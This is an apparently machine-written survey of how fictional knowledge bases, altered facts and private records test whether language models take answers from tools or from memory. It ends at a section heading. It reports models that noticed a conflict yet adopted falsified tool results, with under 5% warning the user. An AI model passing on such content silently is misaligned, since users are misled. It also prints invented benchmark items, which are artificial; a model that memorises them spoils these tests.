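# Fictional knowledge bases as a test of whether language models use their tools or their memory

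## Why a correct answer does not show that the tool was used

A fictional knowledge base is a consistent set of facts about invented people, companies, places or records that a language model can access only through a tool or supplied documents. Researchers build these knowledge bases to test whether a model answers from what it has just looked up or from what it learned in training. Questions about the real world rarely show this, because a model trained on much of the public web can often answer them correctly without looking anything up.

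A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the program to predict the next word across enormous collections of text. Training also stores many facts in the weights. Whatever the model can produce from the weights alone, without a document or tool, is its parametric memory ("parameter" is another word for a weight). This memory is patchy. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on some 14,000 questions and found that accuracy rose with the number of people who read the Wikipedia page on the subject. GPT-3 correctly answered 35% of all the questions, but only 19% of the 4,000 on the most obscure subjects.

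A tool is outside software, such as a search engine or a database. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format (the tool call). The software runs the request, and the result (the tool return) is added to the model's input for the rest of its response. The return may hold a value, an empty list or an error message. The answer need not come from the return. The model's weights help produce every word, including words that match the return.

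Suppose someone asks a model with a search tool for the capital of Germany. The model searches, finds a page that names Berlin, and answers "Berlin" with a citation to that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this question to show that a model can reach the same output in two ways. It may take the answer from the page, or it may recall Berlin from memory and then cite the page because it agrees. The log of tool calls is also the same, since the model searches in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations.

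A first check is to ask the same question without the tool, which is called the closed-book condition. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) does this for every question before showing the model a tool return. If the model answers "Berlin" without the tool, a later "Berlin" with the search tool is almost no evidence that it used the tool. The model could have answered from memory the second time too, though the check does not prove that it did.

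### Two senses of grounding

People who build these systems use "grounded" in two senses. An answer is grounded in the evidential sense if the tool's return supports it, so that a reader can see that the answer follows, and in the causal sense if a different return would have led to a different answer. Wallat and colleagues require both before they call a citation faithful, and they point out that most earlier evaluation checked only for support. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, had drawn much the same distinction between sources that corroborate an output and sources that contributed to it, although their contributing sources were training documents.

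Either kind of grounding can occur without the other. If a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" from memory and attaches a supporting page, its answer is grounded evidentially but not causally. If the tool instead returns text mentioning that Bonn was once the capital of West Germany, and the model carelessly answers "Bonn", the answer is grounded only causally, because the text led to it but does not support it.

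Support and causal dependence also require different tests. A person or a second program can check support afterward by comparing the answer with what the tool returned, but this comparison can't show that the answer depended on the tool. To establish that, a tester must either change what the tool returns and see whether the answer changes, or arrange beforehand, for example with a fictional knowledge base, that the answer could only have come from the tool.

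### How questions about real entities age

A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with reference answers) can test tool use without invented facts if it asks real questions that models cannot answer unaided. But such a test can stop working after the benchmark is released.

MuSiQue is a good example because its makers took such care. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, assembled about 25,000 questions, each a chain of two to four simpler ones. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires first Sam Nujoma and then Hifikepunye Pohamba. They wanted questions that no model could answer without the accompanying paragraphs, and they wrote this down as a condition. For each simple question *q* in a chain, with answer *a*, a strong model *M* that sees no context should fail:

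*M*(*q*; no context) ≠ *a*

In practice they enforced this only on the first question of each chain, discarding those that a model of the time could answer too well without the text. At release the result looked sound. A model that saw only the questions scored 4.6 F1, against 19.6 and 27.0 on two older benchmarks of the same type. (F1 measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference on a scale of 0 to 100, so that "President Barack Obama" earns 80 when the reference is "Barack Obama".)

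In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 1,000 MuSiQue questions without any documents, and it scored 26.1. With a standard keyword search over the paragraphs, it scored 28.8. The search added less than three points, which a reader could not tell from the 28.8 alone. On one of the older benchmarks, a different search method lowered the score from 42.8 to 41.9.

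The rise from 4.6 to 26.1 is not a controlled measurement, because the first score belongs to a small model trained on the benchmark and the second to a far larger general model. F1 also gives partial credit, so a score of 26.1 does not mean that 26% of answers were correct. Still, the rise is unsurprising, because Trivedi and colleagues drew their simple questions from datasets built on English Wikipedia, which is standard training material. On LV-Eval, which replaces keywords and phrases to limit leakage, the same Llama model scored only 6.0 without documents. Part of that low score reflects the benchmark's difficulty, since the best retrieval system in the comparison reached only 12.9.

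Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) went further and designed their benchmark, *ToolQA*, specifically to exclude remembered facts. They argued that existing tests could not separate recall from tool use, so they looked for reference data that models had not seen: recent flight records, tables of rental listings, and a graph of new computer science papers. Without tools, ChatGPT scored 5.6% on the easy questions and 2.0% on the hard ones, while the best systems with tools scored 43.1% and 8.2%.

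One part of ToolQA consisted of 100 school mathematics problems from a public collection, GSM8K, chosen because ChatGPT had failed them. This ties the benchmark to one model's failures in one year. Even then, ChatGPT without tools solved 26 of the 100 in the main experiment. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) warn in *SynthWorlds* that newer models may already have memorised many of the answers. The flight records have the same weakness, because a table from January 2022 was new to the ChatGPT of 2023 but may not be new to models trained since.

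Recent search agents, which are models that browse the web over many steps, have the problem on a larger scale. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first tested models without tools on BrowseComp, a well-known set of difficult web-search questions. Given four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right. When the experimenters restored a search tool but deleted every document that supported an answer, its score fell to 8.0%. The search results therefore influenced its answers without supplying the facts. In every model examined, more than half of the search queries started from something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in a retrieved document, so the agents were largely using the web to confirm guesses.

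Keeping the questions secret would not stop models from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* points out that a model with broad enough knowledge can solve a question that never appeared in its training data. It therefore uses 335 new questions that depend on facts from the preceding 90 days, and every agent scored below 2% on them without tools. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) takes a similar approach, and frontier models scored under 11% without tools and under 50% with them. Recent facts prevent models from relying on memory only until the next round of training, and *EvoBrowseComp* includes an automated process for retiring questions and writing new ones. Invented facts do not have this time limit, as long as the people who invented them keep them private.

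### From altered names to invented ones

The use of invented facts grew out of a cruder method, altering real ones. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another real name, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They then tested whether the model followed the passage or still answered "Germany" from memory. Two years later, one of ToolQA's eight collections was a personal diary with made-up names and events. Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write the diary because real ones would have raised privacy problems. Without tools, ChatGPT correctly answered none of the easy diary questions and 1% of the hard ones.

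Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, made invented names a method for testing reading and explained why they are needed. If a model is given the true sentence "Bigos is a stew" (bigos is a Polish dish) and then says that bigos is a stew, it may have read this in the sentence or remembered the dish. If the sentence is changed to "Bigos is a cake", a model that answers "stew" may have understood the sentence but answered from memory anyway. With "Zorg is a stew", the model has no memory of zorg that could supply or contradict the answer, so the answer reflects only its reading.

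To test this, they took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could already answer and wrote three versions of a one-sentence text for each. For one question, Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights in the true version and for immigrants' rights in the contradicting version, while "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights in the imaginary version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral all scored at or near the maximum on the true version, which reveals little because they could have answered from memory. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 fell below 70 F1, as did GPT-4 under one of two prompts. On the imaginary version, every model was close to perfect again. The low scores on the contradicting version therefore came from the conflict, not from a failure to understand a short sentence.

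Fifty one-line texts make a small and very easy test. The imaginary items proved useful when Basmov and colleagues made the sentences harder. Given a text of the form "If Zorg were a stew", a model should reply that the text does not say what Zorg is. The models often answered as if it did, and memory could not explain these errors because the models had no facts about Zorg to remember.

The distinction still matters for newer models. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found that all nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned less accurately about a document when invented names and figures replaced the real ones.

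### The inference and its premises

Basmov and colleagues put their text straight into the prompt. With a tool in between, the model has to fetch the text first, and the argument becomes one about where information came from. Say a tester invents a shipping firm, Tarnholt Freight, and enters in a database that it employs 4,173 people. A model with access to the database answers "4,173". The reasoning then runs:

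1. The fact is in no training data.
2. A guess would not hit on it.
3. The tool is the only route to it.
4. The answer is right.
5. Therefore the information came through the tool.

This is an argument by elimination, and its conclusion is about grounding in the causal sense. Each premise depends on a different part of the work.

The first premise rests on how the entities are chosen and constructed, and on a search for accidental namesakes. It is never quite certain. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names from the letter patterns of real ones and discards any that match an existing entity, but it does not guarantee that the names were absent from training data, because outsiders cannot fully inspect those data. The premise requires only that the fact be absent, so the name can appear in other contexts. For example, "Zorg" is also the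 villain of the 1997 film *The Fifth Element*, but the premise still holds if no training text describes Zorg as a stew.

Inventing the facts does not by itself stop a model from guessing them. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes how models guess a person's nationality from the look of the name, and how they fall back on a common answer such as "red" when asked about a colour. A model could also reasonably guess "women's rights" for the Zogloxians. The tester has to write facts that are hard to guess, then measure the guessing rate by asking every question closed-book, without the tool. Let *t* be the chance of a right answer if the information came through the tool, and *g* the chance if it did not. A right answer multiplies the odds that the information came through the tool by *t*/*g*. For a yes-or-no question, *g* is about one half, so the odds can at most double. For a headcount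 that could be any four-digit number, *g* is about 1 in 9,000, so the odds can grow by a factor of at most about 9,000.

The third premise depends on how the tester sets up access to the knowledge base. The figure 4,173 must not appear in the instructions, the tool's description, the wording of another question or any file that the model can open without the tool. The fourth premise depends on scoring, because someone has to decide whether to accept "about 4,200" or an answer that gives two figures.

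A wrong answer about Tarnholt Freight does not show that the model ignored the database. The model may have read the right record and then made a mistake in a later step. Gu and colleagues add that failure on purely invented material is also ambiguous, because the task may have been too hard for the model even with real names, or the model may have lacked the background knowledge it normally relies on.

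## Choosing between invented entities, altered facts and private records

A tester can fill a model's company database with three kinds of records. The first kind describes an invented firm, such as Tarnholt Freight with its 4,173 employees. The second gives a false fact about a real firm, for instance that Microsoft was founded in 1983 rather than 1975. The third is true but unpublished, such as an employer's own list of suppliers.

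Both the invented entry and the false one can reveal tool use. A model that answers "1983" for Microsoft almost certainly took the year from the database, because its training data would have led it to 1975. But an answer that doesn't match the database is harder to interpret when the entry is false. A model that answers "1975" may have read the record correctly and still given the year from its training data. A model that gets Tarnholt's headcount wrong had no figure from training to give instead, so it failed either to obtain the record or to use it.

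Invented entities are suited to testing whether a model can obtain a value through a tool and use it. Altered facts can show whether the model answers from the tool or from memory when the two conflict. Like invented entities, private records should be absent from the model's memory, and they also have the irregularities of real data.

### How to alter a fact

Longpre and colleagues turned the altering of facts into a procedure that a program can run over thousands of questions. The program looks for questions whose answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a place. It replaces every mention of the answer in the accompanying passage, and the replacement becomes the new reference answer. The tester chooses the rule for picking replacements. Take the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", with a passage that names Saint Peter:

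- A same-type rule picks another person from the dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant.
- A popularity rule picks a person whose Wikipedia page has a chosen number of readers, such as John Wayne.
- A wrong-type rule picks something that makes no sense, such as the United Nations.
- An alias rule picks another name for the same figure, such as Simon Peter. This creates no conflict, so it shows whether a harmless edit is enough to upset the model.

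Longpre and colleagues counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. If *o* is the share on which the model still gives the original answer after the swap, and *s* the share on which it gives the substitute, then

memorisation ratio = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

A model that gives the original answer on 20 questions in 100, the substitute on 60 and something else on 20 has a ratio of 0.25. The formula leaves out the last 20 answers, which can matter a good deal. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early Google model, on one question set, it rarely gave the substitute more than half of the time and gave the original answer at most 20% of the time. Much of the rest matched neither answer. After training on a different set, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

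Automatic swaps also damage some passages. Human graders found the answer grammatical in 98% of the original passages and in 84% after a same-type swap. Types such as "organisation" are coarse, so a swap can be grammatical and still absurd. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives the example of a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, where the swap changed the answer to "Heartbreak Hotel". A model may reject that answer simply because it names a song rather than a football team.

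Altering a fact also works only if the model remembers the true version. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" When the false statement was about a book's author, the smaller models almost never gave the true author, so they seemed to be following the text. But without the false statement, several of these models could not name a single author correctly. For those models, the altered books were no different from invented ones. Capitals did create a conflict between text and memory, since models above about 1.4 billion weights could recall at least 85% of them.

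The same experiments give reason to distrust any altered-fact score from a single prompt. Changing only the form of the question, while keeping the false statement the same, changed the rate of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points. The largest change occurred in Qwen3-14B, when a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the plain question.

### Why the correctness of both sources matters

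The tool-following rate is the share of questions on which a model's final answer matches the value the tool returned. A model with a rate of 10% on altered facts may be good at spotting false returns, or it may ignore tools even when they are right. If the rate is 90%, the model may be deferring sensibly to a source that is usually better than its memory, or it may repeat anything a tool returns. A tester can tell these apart only by including correct returns as well as false ones, and by knowing in each case whether the model's own answer was right.

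Varlamov and colleagues built MemToC, published in August 2026, around this point. They started from ToolHop, a collection of multi-step questions in which every step has a working tool call and a verified answer. After removing duplicates, steps that required calculation and questions that gave away their own answers, they had 542 short factual questions. They prepared a wrong but plausible value for each. A program produced most of these values, either by drawing them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or by shifting a date. Two annotators wrote the rest and reviewed the full set.

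Each model first answered every question closed-book, and the instructions required a best guess. It then saw the same question with a correct return, a wrong return, an error message or no return at all. With three wordings of the instructions, this makes 542 × 4 × 3 = 6,504 episodes. Because Varlamov and colleagues supplied the return themselves, they knew in advance whether it was right, and the closed-book answer told them whether the model's memory was right. Four cases follow, each with its own target:

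- If memory and tool are both right, the model should give the answer they share.
- If only memory is right, it should keep the remembered answer.
- If only the tool is right, it should follow the tool.
- If both are wrong, it should reject both, point out the disagreement and decline to answer.

A model that always prefers the same source cannot succeed in all four cases. One question asks who played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. Without the tool, the model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model gave that answer instead.

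This was the usual outcome. The table gives results in percent for four instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) with 7 to 9 billion weights, and one larger model.

| Model | Kept a correct remembered answer against a wrong tool | Followed a correct tool when memory was wrong | Repeated a wrong tool when memory was also wrong | Declined to answer after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
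| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 21 | 96 | 85 | 44 |

Together, the columns show that these models follow the tool almost regardless of whether it is right. A tester who used only one kind of return would have missed this, judging the models excellent tool users if the returns were all correct or gullible if they were all wrong. Two annotators read 120 answers that followed a wrong return and found none that mentioned a disagreement.

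The third column counts less against the models than the first. When a model's own answer is a forced guess, there is little reason for it to favor that answer over the database's, and it cannot tell that both are wrong. Some of the correct answers in the first column may also have been shaky guesses, and replacing one of those with a database value is not obviously a mistake.

To fix the problem, Varlamov and colleagues trained Mistral further on examples of the desired behaviour. Its rate of keeping correct answers rose by 41.8 points, but its rate of following a correct tool fell by 27.6 points. The model had mostly learned to distrust tools, and a test made up only of altered facts would have counted this as a success. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to trust its own knowledge where it was confident had a similar effect. The model kept its correct answers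 more often, by 32 points, but it followed correct tools 9 points less often and declined to answer after a tool error 54 points less often.

The choice of wrong value also affects the scores. In an earlier version of MemToC, Varlamov and colleagues replaced 271 of 276 wrong values with values chosen by two annotators, and all five models in that version followed wrong returns 15 to 22 points more often. Rewording the instructions changed a single model's score in the table's first column by 7 to 15 points, enough to reverse the order of the models. The evidence that models generally defer to their tools is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking in the table. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and all the questions come from one collection.

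### False returns from tools that the model calls itself

In MemToC, the model receives a finished tool result and cannot make further calls. Yang, Song and colleagues instead let models decide when and how often to call a tool in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026). They tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a code executor that runs short programs, and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that summarises documents on request. They let each tool produce a normal result, then falsified only the part that mattered for the answer.

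The adoption rate is the share of cases in which false content from a tool's result ends up in the model's final answer. The override rate is the same share, restricted to questions the model can answer without the tool, meaning that it got at least two of three closed-book attempts right. The override rate is the relevant measure of over-trust, because a model is supposed to rely on tools for subjects it knows nothing about.

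| Tool | Task | False content | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A real but wrong value, such as a former German chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summaries drawn from 45 papers and novels | One main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 300 arithmetic problems | Every number multiplied or divided by up to 2, half with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

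Without a tool, all 14 models answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, when falsified search results named him instead. Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. These four models adopted the false value about half of the time, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. They now have successors, but the result shows that this behavior is not limited to small models.

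In the search test, false values had an adoption rate of 68.0% when they were plausible real values, 36.9% when they were invented, such as a chancellor named "Teslan Fengrave", and 12.6% when they were taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. A low adoption rate may therefore be due more to poorly written test items than to a careful model.

Models sometimes noticed a conflict and adopted the false content anyway. Two Qwen models with readable reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code-executor runs in which they adopted the false number. In most of those runs, they had also stated the correct value. Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content warned the user about it.

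A test of tool use has to deliver its items through the tool, because the effect of putting the false value in the prompt instead varies in both size and direction. Six models adopted false code output in 40.2% of cases when it came through the tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied it. For search results, having the user supply them made little difference, and placing them under a heading marked as context raised adoption from 75.4% to 82.7%. In MemToC, presenting the value as a retrieved passage made two of the five models follow wrong values less often and had no clear effect on the rest.

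### When distrusting the tool is the right answer

Tests that use altered facts can penalize a model for a correct answer. If the database says Microsoft was founded in 1983 and the model answers 1975, the model is right, but it loses points if the tester scores grounding as agreement with the database. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses such a score, which measures how far an answer relies on the supplied text. All six models tested scored lower when every sentence in the text contained swapped names. The paper attributes this to the models detecting the false text and hesitating to rely on it, a sensible response that the score counts as weaker grounding.

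The complaint is valid when the instructions don't make clear whether the user wants the truth or the contents of the database. One remedy is to specify this in advance. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), a benchmark from October, still includes questions whose supplied text contradicts real-world knowledge, and it requires the answer to come from the text. Under such a rule, "1975" is an error, though an odd one that few users would mind. Users sometimes need this rule, for example when they ask a model to transcribe a ledger that may contain mistakes.

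Another remedy is to stop treating agreement as good or bad in itself. In MemToC, the answer "1975" would count as a success because the model kept a correct remembered answer. Varlamov and colleagues also asked two annotators which response they preferred in 100 conflict scenarios, without telling them which source was right. The annotators generally preferred an answer that pointed out the disagreement to one that chose a source without mentioning the conflict. A scoring scheme should therefore have a category for answers like "the database gives 1983, but Microsoft was founded in 1975", which a simple match against one value would misjudge.

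It also seems unfair to expect a model to resist a false tool result that it cannot check. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, every further search returned the same falsehood, with the true answer edited out. This may explain why telling models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. The same instruction lowered it from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor, where a model can try a different calculation. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the agent some way to check the doubtful claim in every case.

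With these precautions, altered facts are still a sound test of which source a model follows, but they don't measure well whether it can use a tool. When a model's answer doesn't match the altered fact, it may have failed to use the tool, or it may have retrieved the fact and relied on its memory instead.

### When nothing contradicts the tool

The opposite complaint is that invented entities make the test too easy. People mostly ask about real things, which the model already remembers something about, perhaps from outdated information. A model that correctly reports the headcount of Tarnholt, an invented company, may still answer from memory when asked about Microsoft. Basmov and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-3.5.

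In newer work, the larger danger is the opposite one, that models accept false tool results. Invented entities cannot expose this. If a typing error made the database return 1,473 employees for Tarnholt, the model would have nothing in memory to contradict it. MemToC and the tests by Yang and colleagues revealed high rates of tool-following only because the models had the correct answers in memory.

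How much the conflict matters depends on the task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) compared true, altered and invented items. They turned facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into short data records, then made an altered version of each with swapped real names and an invented version with made-up names. Nine open models wrote the records out as sentences, and another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was to its record. On the 912 records that existed in all three versions, the average ratings out of 5 were 4.49 for true records, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for altered ones.

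These differences are tiny and partly depend on the judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same texts, the gap between true and altered records was 0.18 instead of 0.05, but its ratings agreed less well with those of human raters. One possible reason for the small gap is that the models had not learned these local facts, so the altered records did not conflict with anything in their memory. Even the best model correctly sorted the records into true, altered and invented only 54% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. But the two largest models scored almost the same on records they had classed as altered (4.92) as on those they had classed as true (4.94).

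A more likely explanation is that a direct question prompts a model to draw on its memory, while a request to restate a record mostly does not. The conflict still appeared occasionally. When given a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly.

In many uses of tools, the model has no memory that could conflict with what the tool returns. When a model looks up a customer's order or a patient's next appointment, the record was not in its training data, so it can only report what it finds. Invented entities imitate these uses well. A research assistant that answers questions about public companies also has to handle the harder case, where the tool's results conflict with the model's memory. A test with only invented companies leaves out that case, so the tester should add altered facts.

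### Real names in an invented search environment

A hybrid design keeps the real names and invents what happens to them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, call theirs Mind-ParaWorld. Their benchmark, released in March 2026, has 1,608 questions in 19 subject areas, including footballers, singers and car brands. They built it in these steps:

1. They draw a pair of real entities from the same area, such as Manchester United and Borussia Dortmund.
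2. A language model writes a question about the pair's future. One asks which club got more playing time out of the players under 21 who moved between the two in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons.
3. A second model breaks the question into small facts, invents a value for each and derives the answer. Here an invented player named Ethan Graham plays 1,830 minutes for Dortmund and an invented Milos Petrovic plays 540 for Manchester United, so the answer is Dortmund.
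4. During the test, a third model plays the part of a search engine. It writes four news snippets for each query and may not contradict the invented facts.

The simulated search engine returns a fact only if the query asks for one thing about one entity. A model that pastes in the whole question gets vague commentary, so it has to split the question into single-fact queries. Before release, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check each set of facts for contradictions and work out the answer independently. They discarded 392 of the 2,000 questions because of these checks.

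They could then separate finding evidence from reasoning about it. Given all the facts and no search tool, Qwen3-32B answered 91.0% of the questions correctly. When it had to search for the facts itself, it answered 18.4% correctly and averaged fewer than two searches per question. GPT-5 answered 33.2% correctly, and the best system, MindWatcher 32B, answered 38.6%. Part of the shortfall comes from the rule about queries, which a real search engine does not impose. Qwen3-32B answered 27.2% correctly when it was given advice on how to phrase queries.

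The design uses realistic subjects and leaves no true answer for the model to remember, but the real names still let it guess. A model that knows the two clubs has an even chance of being right on a question with two possible answers. None of the three test settings is closed-book, so the guessing rate is unknown. The best available indication is that Youtu Agent 7B scored 5.5% despite finding under 1% of the facts.

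The questions will also go out of date. The 2026/27 football season is now under way, and models trained on reports of it will have learned the real transfers. For those models, the invented facts will become altered ones, so the benchmark will gradually start to measure something else.

### Records that only their owner can use

Testers don't have to invent private records, which contain odd abbreviations, gaps and near-duplicates that they might not think to make up. A company can use the same data that the model will handle in practice. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) shows what such records can establish and what drawbacks they have.

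Hathidara and colleagues at the software company SAP study models that memorise a catalogue of tools during extra training, so that the models can name the right tool without searching a list. Their main experiments use ToolBench, a catalogue of about 47,000 tools from a public marketplace. This created a contamination problem, because a trained model that knew what a tool did might have learned it in the extra training or earlier from the public web.

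To settle the matter, they repeated the memorising stage on a company's private catalogue of 8,283 tools, 918 for human resources and 7,365 for finance. After training, Gemma3-4B correctly answered 50% of multiple-choice questions about the human resources tools and 52% about the finance tools, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions it scored 67% and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the catalogue had never been public, the model must have learned these facts in the extra training. The experiment tests knowledge of the tools, not of what they return, but the case for fictional knowledge bases relies on the same process of elimination.

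Nobody outside SAP can repeat the test on the company catalogue, because Hathidara and colleagues released their software and the ToolBench questions but not the catalogue. Readers have to trust them that it never appeared in public, and cannot check the catalogue questions for ambiguities or easy guesses. Other laboratories cannot test their own models on it. Publishing the catalogue would solve these problems but destroy its value as unseen material. Personal data, as with the diary in ToolQA, also raise privacy concerns.

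Private records are therefore most useful to their owner, as a last check before a system is deployed. For a test that others will use, the owner can keep the records' layout, including gaps and abbreviations, and replace the contents with invented data.

### Matching items to questions

The table lists which items suit each research question and what else a tester has to measure to interpret the result.

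| Research question | Suitable items | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model obtain a value through the tool and use it? | Invented entities | How often it guesses the value closed-book |
| Which source does it follow when tool and memory disagree? | Altered facts about well-known entities | Its closed-book answer to each question, and the effect of rewording |
| Does it follow the tool when the tool is right and resist when it is wrong? | Real entities with both correct and false returns, as in the work of Varlamov and colleagues | Whether memory and tool are each right, and whether the answer mentions the conflict |
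| Can it plan a search that needs many facts? | Real names with invented future events, as in the work of Chen and colleagues | Its score with all the facts supplied, and its closed-book score |
| How much does familiarity with real names help it? | Matched pairs, which put the same question and documents in a real and an invented version | Whether the two versions are equally difficult |
| Will it work on one organisation's data? | Private records | Whether any of the records have ever been public |

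## Building the fictional knowledge base

A tester builds a fictional knowledge base in a fixed order, starting with a schema and then adding the entities, the relations between them and their attribute values. The tester uses these facts to write the records or documents that the tool will return, and finally the questions and their answers. A world of two companies and five people is enough to show every step. One of the companies is Tarnholt Freight, from the earlier examples.

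### A world of seven entities

A schema lists the types of entity a world can contain, the relations that can hold between them and the attributes of each type. The example has two types, people and companies. Each person works for one company, reports to at most one other person and has a five-digit badge number. Each company has a headcount and may hire another company to carry its goods. The schema also needs rules about which facts can be true together. Here, each person must work for the same company as their manager, and a chain of managers cannot loop back on itself.

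Mistakes in building the knowledge base can make questions unusable later. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, each with a tool whose description stated what it could look up. But 336 questions were about something outside the tool's stated purpose, and the researchers had to leave them out of their main analysis. Using a program that builds questions only from fields in the schema prevents this mistake.

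Next come the names, which still have to pass a search for real namesakes, and then the relations. Relations come before attribute values because some values depend on them. In a family, for example, a mother's date of birth has to be earlier than her daughter's. Badge numbers depend on nothing else, so a random number generator can supply them. The result is 16 facts, each in the form of a triple (subject, relation, value):

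| Subject | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilka Morvane | works for | Tarnholt Freight |
| Joren Taskell | works for | Tarnholt Freight |
| Runa Stelvick | works for | Tarnholt Freight |
| Petra Quillasen | works for | Brindlow Glass |
| Davit Orrelby | works for | Brindlow Glass |
| Joren Taskell | reports to | Ilka Morvane |
| Runa Stelvick | reports to | Joren Taskell |
| Davit Orrelby | reports to | Petra Quillasen |
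| Ilka Morvane | badge number | 70418 |
| Joren Taskell | badge number | 28365 |
| Runa Stelvick | badge number | 91752 |
| Petra Quillasen | badge number | 46093 |
| Davit Orrelby | badge number | 53827 |
| Tarnholt Freight | headcount | 4,173 |
| Brindlow Glass | headcount | 1,862 |
| Brindlow Glass | ships with | Tarnholt Freight |

The table includes only three of Tarnholt's 4,173 employees, so "How many people work for Tarnholt Freight?" has two defensible answers, 3 and 4,173. The tester should ask for the company's headcount instead.

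### From facts to records

A program can now collect all the triples about one subject into a record. If the model looks up Runa Stelvick, the tool returns this:

```
{"status": "ok",
 "data": {"name": "Runa Stelvick",
          "works_for": "Tarnholt Freight",
          "reports_to": "Joren Taskell",
          "badge_number": "91752"}}
```

Sethi and colleagues use this layout, with a status followed by the data. The tester could also turn the same triples into prose: "Runa Stelvick works for Tarnholt Freight, where she reports to Joren Taskell. Her badge number is 91752." Prose tests reading as well as lookup, and it resembles the documents that many real tools return. It also makes errors more likely. The pronouns in this example add a fact that is not in the table, that Runa is a woman.

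### Questions with computed answers

A one-step question needs a single triple. For example, the triple (Runa Stelvick, badge number, 91752) answers the question "What is Runa Stelvick's badge number?"

A two-step question joins two triples, with the value of the first serving as the subject of the second. "What is the badge number of the person Runa Stelvick reports to?" has this derivation:

1. (Runa Stelvick, reports to, *x*) gives *x* = Joren Taskell.
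2. (Joren Taskell, badge number, *y*) gives *y* = 28365.

The model has to make two lookups, because Runa's record contains Joren's name but not his badge number. If it stops after the first lookup and gives the only badge number it has retrieved, which is Runa's, it will answer 91752. The tester can recognise this error more easily because both lookups return a badge number.

The two-step question has only one answer because nobody in this world has two managers. "Who works for Tarnholt Freight?" has three answers. A tester who lists them by hand may miss one, but a database query finds them all. A query can also count and add, so the tester can ask questions whose answers aren't in any single record. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, uses queries this way to answer questions such as how much rent a landlord receives in total in a given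 month.

Such questions only work if all the records describe the same world. Roig warns against generating each document separately with random names. In the example, a staff evaluation might then list Joren as Runa's manager while a shipping report lists Petra, who works for a different company. Roig's program therefore fills a database with people, companies and their relations before writing any documents. The same sales agents appear in its leases, field reports and staff evaluations, so one can ask which manager wrote the most evaluations in a quarter. These questions are also harder for models. With documents totalling about 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Qwen3-Next-80B, the best model overall, correctly answered 94.0% of questions about single documents and 80.8% of those that combined several.

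### Why the facts come before the text

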